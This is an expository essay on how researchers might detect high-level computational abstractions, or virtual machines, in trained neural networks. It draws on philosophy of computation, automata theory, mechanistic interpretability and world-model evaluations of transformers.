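# Detecting high-level computational abstractions in learned systems from mechanisms and behaviour

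## What is a virtual machine, and what would detecting one in a learned system mean?

A virtual machine is a running system of interacting abstract parts, such as chess pieces or files, that a lower-level machine implements. The usual example is a computer playing chess. When the opponent's queen attacks the computer's king, the computer moves the king or puts a piece in the way, and the natural explanation is that the king was under threat. The laws of physics describe the currents in the computer's transistors but have no term for kings, and a complete record of the voltages would contain no entry for a threat. The threat still affected the move, since without it the computer would probably have moved something else.

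The engineers who wrote the chess program already know that it keeps track of kings. A neural network's workings come from training rather than design, so a network that plays chess may keep track of kings and threats, or of quite different things that happen to produce good moves. Researchers can try to find out which it is by observing the network's behaviour, or by measuring and altering its internal parts, but it is not obvious that either approach is enough.

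### A program and a running machine

The chess example comes from Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher who developed much of this view of virtual machines, partly with his colleague Ron Chrisley. Sloman (2011), in *Evolution*, separated three things that people often confuse. Mathematical models, such as numbers and proofs, are static and cannot cause anything. Physical machines consist of atoms, voltages and switches. Running virtual machines, such as games, spelling checkers and operating systems, do cause things, including changes on a screen or hard drive. The phrase "the Java virtual machine" obscures this distinction because it refers to an abstract specification, which does nothing by itself.

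A program is inert in the same way. It is text that can sit on a disk for years. Starting it creates a virtual machine, and starting it twice creates two. Rapaport (2005) held that a computational process implements a program, which in turn implements an algorithm. The difference between a program and its running instances has practical consequences. Suppose an aircraft's control system consists of three computers that run the same program and vote on the result. One fast computer could simulate all three, and the system would be mathematically the same. But as Sloman points out, an engineer who cares about reliability will still want three separate computers.

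Implementation usually goes through several layers. In a word processor, the top layer contains lines and paragraphs. The next layer down contains bit patterns, where neighbouring stretches of text may be stored far apart in memory, each with the address of the next. The text has an order only because the software follows those addresses. Circuits lie below the bit patterns, and atoms lie below the circuits. A physical system implements an abstract machine only at the lowest step. Higher up, one machine implements another by running a program. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* discusses this second case because theories of implementation had tended to neglect it.

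The same upper layer can also rest on very different lower layers, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Marr (1982) mentions a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe. Many people had programmed it on ordinary computers, and W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built it out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. Sloman points out that even on one computer, repeating the same edit to the same document may change the hardware in quite different ways, which makes it harder to recognise a virtual machine by the physical changes in its hardware.

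Two observers can also study the same kind of trained network and disagree about whether they have found one machine or several, because they are describing it at different levels of abstraction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Earlier analyses had disagreed about how such networks work because their circuits differ. The paper found that the differing circuits implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem from number theory.

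Sloman also makes a stronger claim, that "threat" cannot be defined in the language of physics at all. He argues that it can't be defined by listing every physical arrangement that would count as a threat in some chess computer, because the list has no end in sight and deciding what belongs on it requires the specification of the chess machine. He concedes in a footnote that the point about "threat" needs more discussion than he gives it. Scheutz (2014), in *Virtual Machines*, set out to build a formal account of implementation that does not require the upper machine's concepts to reduce to those of the lower one. Detection needs only the weaker claim that a voltmeter does not register threats, so anyone who finds one in a machine must have got the concept from somewhere other than the readings.

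### One state at a time, or many at once

Functionalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and by its effects in combination with other states. Sloman and Chrisley argued in 2003 that most philosophers had a needlessly narrow version in mind, which they called atomic-state functionalism, where a system is in one indivisible state at a time. A simple drinks machine fits this version well. If it is in the state "fifty pence paid" and a coin goes in, it moves to the state "one pound paid" or releases a can. A table listing each state, each input and the result of each combination describes the machine completely.

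Their alternative is virtual machine functionalism, which Sloman describes in *Virtual Machine Functionalism* as a view about networks of processes that coexist, interact and may run at different speeds. His example is an ordinary computer, which may be managing files, checking security and running a game at the same time. These processes need not be synchronised. They share some of the hardware, and housekeeping routines move their data around while they run.

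The second view changes the problem of detection, whether or not either view is correct as a theory of mind. Suppose a system has twenty parts, each of which can be on or off. An observer who treats the system as atomic faces 1,048,576 possible total states. An observer who knows the parts needs only twenty short descriptions and an account of how the parts affect one another. But nothing in the total states marks where one part ends and the next begins, so the second observer has to find the division before using the shorter description. If the parts run at their own speeds, the same activity in one part will occur alongside different activity in the others each time. Some processes may never affect the system's behaviour.

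### Ontology, syntax and representation

To identify which virtual machine a system is running, an observer has to establish at least the system's ontology, syntax and representational structure. Its ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that its internal states distinguish. Its syntax is the set of rules it uses to build representations from reusable parts, so that the arrangement of the parts matters. Its representational structure is how its internal states carry the information it uses, including which information is explicit and which has to be worked out.

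These can vary separately. For example, a cash register might store a price of thirty-seven pence as the digits 37, with the tens digit on the left.

- Change only the representational structure, and the register stores 100101, the binary form. It still deals in prices, and a digit's place still fixes its value in the same way. What has changed, as Marr explains, is what is easy to get at: it is now simple to check whether a number is a power of 2 and hard to check whether it is a power of 10.
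- Change only the syntax, and the register stores 73, under the rule that the smaller power comes first. The digits still stand for the same multiples of ten and one, and the price is the same.
- Change only the ontology, and the register also keeps track of stock. The digits 37, in the old order, can now stand for a price or for a number of tins on the shelf, and the register handles the two differently.

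Real systems rarely differ in syntax alone or representational structure alone. Roman numerals differ from Arabic numerals in both. XXXVII uses different symbols from 37 and a different rule for combining them, and multiplication becomes laborious.

Here, "representation" means an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses for that information. Marr used the word differently, for a whole scheme, such as the binary system, together with a specification of how the scheme applies. The requirement that the system use the information excludes many states. For example, the casing of a busy cash register may get warmer as the day's sales go up, but the register makes no use of its warmth. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, draw on philosophers who tie what a state represents to its causal role,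 meaning both what produces it and what it affects.

With a programming language, someone writes much of this down in advance. The documentation of Poplog, a programming environment, says that defining a language means specifying what sorts of objects exist, what actions a program can perform on them, and the syntax for referring to them. It adds that the objects, such as lists and strings, are not physical things one could see by opening the machine.

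### Marr's levels

Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level is what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is how those are physically realised. A cash register, for example, performs addition, using decimal digits and a rule for carrying, which are realised in wheels or wires.

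Piccinini (2025) argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that this scheme leaves out a level. He puts the computational architecture, for example a processor with a separate memory, between the algorithm and the hardware. An algorithm can run only on an architecture that supports it, so evidence about hardware can rule algorithms out. He applies this argument to the theory that the brain processes language-like symbols much as a digital computer does, which he thinks neuroscience already refutes.

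A claim that a network runs a particular virtual machine is a claim about its algorithm, and perhaps its architecture. Evidence about the problem being solved is easily mistaken for evidence about the algorithm. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this has happened with human thought. People often behave as a system of symbols and rules would, but this may be because such a system correctly describes the problem they are solving, while their minds work more like a neural network that closely approximates the symbolic answer. Similarly, a network that makes only legal chess moves could be approximating the rules without representing them as symbols.

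### Neural networks, briefly

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input.

Geiger and colleagues use a network small enough to follow by hand, with four inputs, two middle layers of four units each, and one output. The first unit in the first middle layer has a weight of 1 from the first input and −1 from the second, so it subtracts the second input from the first. It then sets any negative result to zero. The unit next to it does the same with the two inputs swapped. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the two activations are 1 and 0. If the inputs are equal, both activations are zero, so the pair encodes whether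 the first two inputs match. Another pair does the same for the third and fourth inputs, and the rest of the network computes whether the two comparisons agree.

Researchers have two basic ways of looking for such information when they do not already know it is there. The first is to train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen property from a network's activations. A probe on the first pair of units could easily learn to detect whether the first two inputs match. This would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The second is to intervene, which means deliberately changing an internal state to see what effect it has. If researchers feed in 1 and 0 as the first two inputs and then set both units to zero, the later layers behave exactly as if those inputs had been equal, which is evidence that the network uses the information.

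The weights of a large network are set by training rather than chosen in this way. Training starts from more or less random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Most large language models are transformers, trained mainly to predict the next token. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a set of activations for each one. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets the activations for one token draw on those for others. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of training as a solution in the form of billions of weighted connections, in which the algorithms need not sit in any particular place.

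### The missing source code

Engineers know what a computer is running because they have the source code and trust the compiler, which translates that code into instructions for the hardware. Sloman observes that even the people who designed a piece of software could not tell that it was running by opening the computer and studying the patterns of physical activity. The compiler is meant to make the physical machine behave as the source code requires, and if something goes wrong, the engineer usually corrects the code and compiles it again. This is why Sloman (1998), in *Supervenience and Implementation*, could say that there is no mystery about how operating systems or theorem-provers exist in physical machines, because people know how to make them.

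Training leaves no such text. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, who did much to found the study of networks' internal mechanisms, compared training with software engineering. Software engineers go from a goal to source code and then to a compiled program, whereas training goes from a goal straight to the weights, with nothing like source code in between.

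Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its architecture to the processor or virtual machine on which the program runs. Engineers designed the architecture, so that virtual machine is already known. Detection is aimed at whatever virtual machine training has built on top of it, much as a chess game runs on top of an operating system. Olah also explains why having the weights is not enough. A line of code such as "y = x + 5" means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Someone studying a compiled program has no variable names and must first decide which stretches of memory count as variables, which is hard even for ordinary software.

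The training objective is the one written record of a trained network's purpose, and it is of some use. Ku and colleagues describe work in which researchers reasoned from the objective of predicting the next token that language models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this ought not to matter. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4, a model from 2023, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, a difference that no ordinary counting program would show. The objective helped to predict the errors, but it did not reveal what procedure GPT-4 was following when it got the answer right.

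An algorithm should be a short and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) therefore finds it unsatisfying to call a network an algorithm just because its weights specify every step of the computation. The paper makes the requirement of shortness precise. For a chosen function f, a program P has a succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A whose size is at most f(size of P). A network without a succinct algorithm lacks the kind of higher-level organisation that people usually mean by an algorithm. So a search for a virtual machine can find nothing because there is none to find, which is a different result from missing one that exists.

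With no source code to consult, investigators must rely on behaviour, mechanism, or both. Ku and colleagues note that the weights of many leading systems are not available outside the companies that made them, so everyone else can study only behaviour. Investigators who have the weights can record and change every activation, which gives them better access than any neuroscientist has to a brain. According to Geiger and colleagues, the only limit is how much computation their tools need. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes one ambition for this access, which is to specify a network's whole computation as explicitly as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms. Geiger and colleagues also recall a long tradition of argument that even with perfect access to a brain, most of the work of explaining thought would remain. Similarly, an investigator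 who has measured every weight and activation may still lack the concepts needed to explain them, particularly if the network's categories are not ones that people use.

The question is unusually literal for *Neural Computers* (2026), which trained video-generating networks on text, user actions and screen images to act as a command-line terminal or a graphical desktop. The hope is that a single learned internal state can take over the roles that an operating system and its programs normally play. Suppose a user creates a file and its name appears on the screen. In an ordinary computer, the file still exists after its name scrolls out of view, and other programs can open it. The network's state might contain something that does the same job, or only what the network needs to draw a plausible next image. To check, a user could clear the screen, do other work, and ask for a list of files an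 hour later. Someone with access to the activations could also look for the state that carries the file's name, alter it, and see whether the name in the list changes.

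## What can input-output behaviour alone reveal?

Suppose two sealed machines each read a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. After every digit, a lamp on each machine shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Machine A has two internal states, "odd" and "even", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. Machine B has four states because it counts the 1s modulo 4, returning to 0 after 3. Its lamp shows "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. After the input 1101, A is in "odd", B is in state 3, and both lamps show "odd". One more 1 takes A to "even" and B to 0, and both lamps show "even".

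Machine A tracks only whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s, while machine B counts 1s modulo 4. Both lamps show only whether the count is odd or even, so watching them can't reveal this difference in the machines' internal states, whatever the input. An engineer could wire a bell to B to ring on every fourth 1 without adding memory, but A doesn't store enough information to do this.

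### The smallest machine and the running one

In 1956, the mathematician Edward F. Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a sealed machine with finitely many states by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs. He showed that for any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would behave differently later. For example, a machine might correctly output "odd" or "even" for a thousand digits and then output only "even".

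The experimenter can learn more by knowing an upper limit on the number of states. If any input sequence can distinguish two states of a machine with n states, a sequence of at most n − 1 inputs can. Given such a limit, and provided that the machine can always get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment determines how it will respond to every future input. Moore also showed that all machines with that behaviour share a smallest version, which is unique except for the names of its states. An experimenter who had B's full design could find this version by merging states that always lead to the same outputs. Merging state 0 with state 2 and state 1 with state 3 gives A. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes a history of the subject that traces this merging procedure to David Huffman in 1954 and to Moore.

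The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s, explains why behaviour can reveal only the smallest machine. Two input histories are equivalent if every possible continuation produces the same outputs after both. For the lamp, 11 and 1111 are equivalent, but 1 belongs to a different class. The theorem states that the smallest machine has exactly one state for each class. A "state" in this sense is a set of equivalent histories, so we can define it without knowing what is inside the box. This definition therefore excludes any distinction that never affects future output, such as B's distinction between 11 and 1111.

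Dana Angluin turned the idea into an efficient learning algorithm in 1987. Her learner can query the machine's response to any string it chooses. It can also propose a complete machine to a teacher, which either confirms the proposal or supplies a string on which it fails. The learner keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation it has tried. With the lamp machines, the empty history gives "even", 1 gives "odd", and 11 gives "even". The row for 11 matches the row for the empty history, so the learner proposes a two-state machine and the teacher confirms it. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the smallest machine and the length of the teacher's longest counterexample.

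Angluin's learner gives the same answer for A and B. It also depends on a teacher, which a sealed box does not provide. In practice an investigator has to replace the teacher with many test strings, and Moore's machine that sticks after a thousand digits may pass all of them. Researchers who can read the internal states of neural networks have used those states to extract automata from the networks.

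Designers often have good reasons to build a system that is larger than the smallest machine with the same behaviour. For example, Moore's procedure reduces an aircraft's three voting computers to one, which removes the redundancy that the engineers built in deliberately. Training does not obviously favour the smallest machine either.

### Lookup tables and interchangeable representations

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation up to some fixed length, all written in advance by a team of programmers. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next reply. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence of its own. He concluded that intelligence is not simply a capacity to give sensible responses, but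 also depends on how a system produces them.

A lookup table is a machine that keeps a separate state for every input history. For the lamp task with strings of up to 20 digits, the table needs 2,097,151 entries to produce the same outputs as machine A, which has two states. A table for conversation would be far larger, since a 30-character keyboard can produce about 10⁸⁸ strings of 60 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. These sizes don't undermine Block's argument, which concerns what intelligence is and requires only that the machine be conceivable. But they help with detection, because an investigator who knows a system's approximate size can rule out a complete table for any rich task. A partial table combined with some general rules may still be small enough to fit.

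The psychologist John Anderson reached a similar conclusion about plausible theories. Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that nobody can evaluate a claim about a representation without specifying the processes that operate on it. *On the Forms of Mental Representation* illustrates this with a geometry question. To find out whether one line crosses another, a solver could prove a theorem from axioms, solve a pair of equations using the coordinates of the points, or draw the figure and look. Each method uses a different representation and a different process but gives the same answer.

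Suppose a theory has a process T that takes one internal state to the next. A rival theory represents the same states in a different code, and an invertible function f translates each original state into that code. The rival can use the process f T f⁻¹, which translates its code back into the original form, applies T, and translates the result forward again. It translates back once more to produce the output. The rival's behaviour is identical at every step because the change of process cancels the change of representation. A cash register that stores prices in binary can therefore produce the same outputs as one that stores them in decimal.

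Anderson also built a deliberately crude picture theory to show how hard such theories are to refute. It stores a chess endgame as several overlapping grids of coloured dots, linked to strings of words such as "knight attacks king". Critics of picture theories had objected that people can call up an image directly from a description like "my living room", which they could not do if they had to search through uninterpreted pictures. Anderson's theory answers this objection by using the verbal labels as an index. He concluded that nobody would be able to establish whether an internal representation is pictorial or propositional without decisive physiological data. He was more hopeful about establishing whether people have one code or two, because simplicity and efficiency might settle that question.

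### Timing, errors and the functional architecture

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. He alleged several fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. This objection has some force. The proposition "the cup is next to the plate" does not specify which side the cup is on, but an ordinary picture of the two must. If a picture theory and a propositional theory draw different distinctions, no one-to-one translation exists between them. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credit merely because it can accommodate data that support an image theory. A process adjusted to make a representation fit one experiment may fail to fit the next.

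If timing counts as part of behaviour, the binary cash register no longer imitates the decimal one perfectly, because translation takes time. A decimal register can check whether a price is a multiple of ten from the last digit alone, but a binary register has to process the whole number, so its delay increases with length. The binary register has the advantage in checking for multiples of eight, because it needs only the last three bits. An investigator who measures the delays for both checks over many prices would have good reason to prefer one hypothesis about which base the register uses.

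Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist and philosopher on the propositional side of the imagery debate, published his own critique of Anderson in 1979. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* describes him as holding that "relative complexity evidence" is the main way to choose between programs with the same behaviour. This evidence consists of how time, errors or another measure of effort varies between inputs. Absolute times reveal little, since a faster computer shortens all of them, but their ratios may stay the same. Errors can be informative even without timing data. For example, a register that confuses 37 with 73 probably stores digits, and a system's failure on rearrangements of familiar material is evidence about its syntax.

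But to interpret the measurements, an investigator has to know which operations are basic. Pylyshyn called these operations, together with the memory and the means of control, the functional architecture. Suppose one computer has multiplication as a basic operation, which takes the same time for all numbers of ordinary size, while another runs a program that multiplies by repeated addition, so the time depends on the numbers. Someone who sees the first computer's constant delay but assumes it has the second's architecture will wrongly conclude that it did not multiply.

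Pylyshyn used this idea to distinguish two ways a model can match a person or a machine. Weakly equivalent systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, as machines A and B do. Strongly equivalent systems also go through the same steps, on the same functional architecture. He wanted strong equivalence from any program offered as an explanation of thought.

Pylyshyn also proposed that anything belonging to the human architecture should not change with what a person believes or wants. This test matters because beliefs can affect timing too. In experiments by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, people who scanned across an imagined map took longer to reach more distant places, as if they were looking over an inner picture. Pylyshyn replied that people know that looking across a real map takes longer over greater distances, and may have been reproducing that delay. The effect of distance could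 disappear when the instructions did not suggest scanning. The delays therefore did not establish that the architecture contained a picture.

Timing is even less informative for a standard transformer. The network carries out the same sequence of multiplications and additions for each token, whatever the token means, so an easy step and a hard one take about the same time. A language model that writes out its reasoning may write more for harder problems, which an observer can measure, but the delay per token still gives almost no information about the algorithm. The main extra source of evidence is therefore errors, such as GPT-4's mistakes in counting letters.

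### Processes that never reach the output

Sloman and Chrisley's version of functionalism allows for detached processes, which run without affecting the system's outputs. Strong equivalence alone does not help an outsider find them. A computer that answers arithmetic questions could play chess against itself when idle, without ever displaying a move. The chess process has states, rules and causes, and a threat to a king affects the next move. Someone who types in sums and reads the answers could do so for years without learning about the chess.

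The observer could learn something by also measuring the computer's power use and response times. The chess process uses electricity, so the computer consumes more power than arithmetic requires. If the two processes share a processor, the answers may also arrive later when the chess position is complicated. Either measurement would be good evidence that the computer is doing something besides producing the answers. It would not show that the other process is chess, because a search for prime numbers might use the same amount of power and cause the same delays.

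A detailed power measurement can reveal much more to someone who already has a hypothesis. In 1999, Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed how to recover a smart card's secret encryption key from its power consumption. They knew the card's encryption algorithm, so they could predict how the power should vary under each guess about part of the key. An observer who had never heard of chess would have no such predictions to test.

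In a neural network, a process detached from the output may use little or no extra electricity, because the hardware computes every unit's activation whether or not the output depends on it. Training gives some reason to think that large detached processes are uncommon, since it adjusts weights according to their effect on the outputs and so doesn't directly support a fully detached process. But some could remain from earlier stages of training, and other processes could affect the output only for inputs that no tester has tried.

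### Recovering a network's weights

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that queries alone are often enough to recover the layers, weights and biases of a network of ReLU units. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes the total on unchanged when it is positive.

Such a network's output is made of flat pieces joined at creases, a little like folded paper. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and then the rate changes. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm exploits these changes:

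1. It queries points along random lines and narrows down the places where the slope changes.
2. Around each such place it takes more measurements, to find the direction in which the crease runs.
3. It checks whether the crease continues perfectly straight far away. If so, the crease belongs to a unit in the first layer, and its equation gives that unit's incoming weights, apart from their overall scale and sign.
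4. It follows the remaining creases, which belong to deeper units and bend where they cross the creases of earlier ones. The amount of bending reveals the weight between the two units, and the algorithm can also work out the missing signs.

Some ambiguity always remains, because the output stays the same if the units in a layer are reordered along with their connections, or if a unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved. Allowing for these symmetries, the theorem covers almost all networks in which the creases of connected units meet and different patterns of active units produce different flat pieces. In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers very accurately, including networks trained to classify handwritten digits. It also recovered most of the second layer in small two-layer networks.

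Queries cannot recover every weight. Suppose that whenever one unit is active, the next unit is inactive. Then a small change in the weight between them does not change the output, so no query can reveal the weight's value. The difference between states 0 and 2 in machine B is hidden for the same reason.

Moore's results still stand because Rolnick and Körding assume that the system is a layered ReLU network that returns precise numbers. If an ordinary program computed the same function, it would produce the same creases, and the algorithm would report a network that did not exist. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs also defeats the method. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) lists scaling up and handling complex architectures among its weaknesses, and notes that a rival method by Carlini and colleagues needs far fewer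 queries but requires knowing the architecture in advance.

Even perfectly recovering a network's weights from its input-output behaviour would only give the investigator what anyone with access to the network already has. Finding the algorithm that the weights implement would take further analysis, as it did for the networks that learned modular addition.

### Testing for a learned world model

An investigator may also start with a particular high-level machine and ask whether a network behaves as if it had learned it. For a network that plays a board game, this machine might be the set of possible positions and the rules for moving between them. Researchers often call such a structure a world model. A common test checked how often the network's preferred next move was legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why that is a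 poor test, using a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a player who chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of anything.

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two of these positions, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be very long, so Vafa and colleagues designed two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test gives a network two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether it allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. It takes the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not the other, and checks whether the network makes the same distinction.

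They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three produced valid routes for at least 96% of new pairs of places. The table gives the results of the old and new tests; a perfect map would score 1.00 on each of the last three.

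| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network could almost always tell different situations apart, and a probe could read its location from its activations. But half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the network's directions, the map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. To check whether the network might have had a good map and only made occasional mistakes, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map.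 The map reconstructed from those directions was much closer to Manhattan.

The researchers also forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing a turn with the network's least preferred legal turn. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still completed 93% of its routes when half the turns were replaced. So training on more varied journeys had produced something closer to a map, even though the networks had scored almost the same on the older tests. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a network trained on synthetic games did well on the new tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

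A practical weakness of these tests is that someone has to choose how probable a continuation must be before the network counts as allowing it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoided this choice by looking for illegal moves in chess. They trained 24 transformers and had an adversary play white against each of them. The adversary chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the networks was reliable. One network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when white played the legal moves the network rated most probable, 67% when white played at random, and 97% against the adversary.

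Another of their adversaries chose moves that made a probe misread the board. If the network had used the board the probe read, this should have been a good way to cause illegal moves. Against the same network, it worked in only 54% of games, less often than choosing moves at random. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that in most of their networks, the board states that probes extract have no causal role in choosing the next move.

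These tests can show that a network does not behave like the proposed machine, but not what it does instead. If the network passes, the ambiguity of A and B remains. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more by training networks further on small sets of examples from new tasks and studying how the networks generalised. A network that has learned a world model should readily learn other tasks that depend on the same states. This method goes beyond observing the behaviour of a fixed machine, since the extra training changes the weights.

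Their main example was planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also explained much else. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet, but it predicted the rest poorly. When they searched for a formula to summarise its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three did not include the distance between the planet and the sun. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

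Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the current Othello board. It often drew the wrong board, but the legal moves on that board were frequently the same as on the right one. In tests on new tasks, the networks also tended to group positions that had the same legal next moves. This grouping resembles the Myhill–Nerode classes, except that the futures are only one move long, and it is roughly what training on the next token rewards.

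Replying to the planetary result in *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the positions were encoded. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which tokens were close together. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

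With 100 past positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. The researchers call the long-memory networks Keplerian and the short-memory ones Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately over long periods, so better predictions did not indicate that a network had learned the more fundamental law. The two labels are based on probes of the networks' activations, which don't establish whether the networks use these quantities.

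## Does a system's physical structure settle which computation it performs?

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that a machine's physical structure does not settle which computation it performs. If the proof works, an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton without inputs, meaning every machine that has finitely many states and runs through them unaided. Someone who opened the two sealed machines would expect to tell them apart easily, because one two-position switch is enough for A, while B's parts must have at least four possible arrangements. That expectation assumes that physical structure does settle the computation.

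### A rock and a wall

Putnam's argument needs four premises:

1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason is that electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks are always reaching it.
2. Any collection of total states counts as a physical state, however little its members have in common.
3. An object implements an automaton over some period if we can map the object's states to the automaton's states so that each physical state causes a change to one that matches the automaton's next state.
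4. The rock's state in one minute causes its state in the next, because its total state and the outside influences on it together determine what follows.

Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock passes through a series of total states. We can call the collection of states from the first minute s1, the collection from the second minute s2, and so on. By the first premise, these collections do not overlap. We can then write the successive states of any automaton next to the minutes. The table does this for a clock that alternates between "tick" and "tock" and for a simple traffic light.

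| Minute beginning | Rock's state | Clock | Traffic light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | s1 | tick | red |
| 12:01 | s2 | tock | green |
| 12:02 | s3 | tick | amber |
| 12:03 | s4 | tock | red |
| 12:04 | s5 | tick | green |
| 12:05 | s6 | tock | amber |
| 12:06 | s7 | tick | red |

The second premise allows us to treat "s1, s3, s5 or s7" as a single physical state and map it to "tick". We treat the remaining collections as another state and map it to "tock". The rock then alternates between the two as the clock requires. If we group the same seven minutes differently, the rock runs through the states of the traffic light. For an automaton with more states, we only need to divide the time more finely.

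Putnam argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has the same behaviour. He did not claim that a rock implements automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock cannot read digits or light a lamp. If he is right, machine A implements B's automaton, and opening the boxes would tell us no more about which automaton each machine implements than watching the lamps.

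In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 lecture, Searle (2002) similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same form as the program. A big enough wall, he said, would run every program. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he also objected that a carburettor is defined by its physical effects and a computation is not. Nobody can build a carburettor out of pigeons, but Pylyshyn had written that a group of pigeons could carry out a computation if trained to peck in the right way. Searle concluded that, under any definition, a physical state is computational only because someone interprets it as a 0 or a 1. If so, nobody can discover a computation in a physical system, and the search for virtual machines in neural networks is a mistake.

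### What an implementation has to get right

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most detailed reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He accepted the first premise. He also accepted strange collections of states, because he doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural ones. But he rejected the claim about causes. If "tick" causes "tock", the rock must go from tick to tock however it got into tick. Yet if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither collection. Putnam could derive the rock's next state only by using information about outside influences during the next minute, and Chalmers objected that this assumes most of what the derivation should prove.

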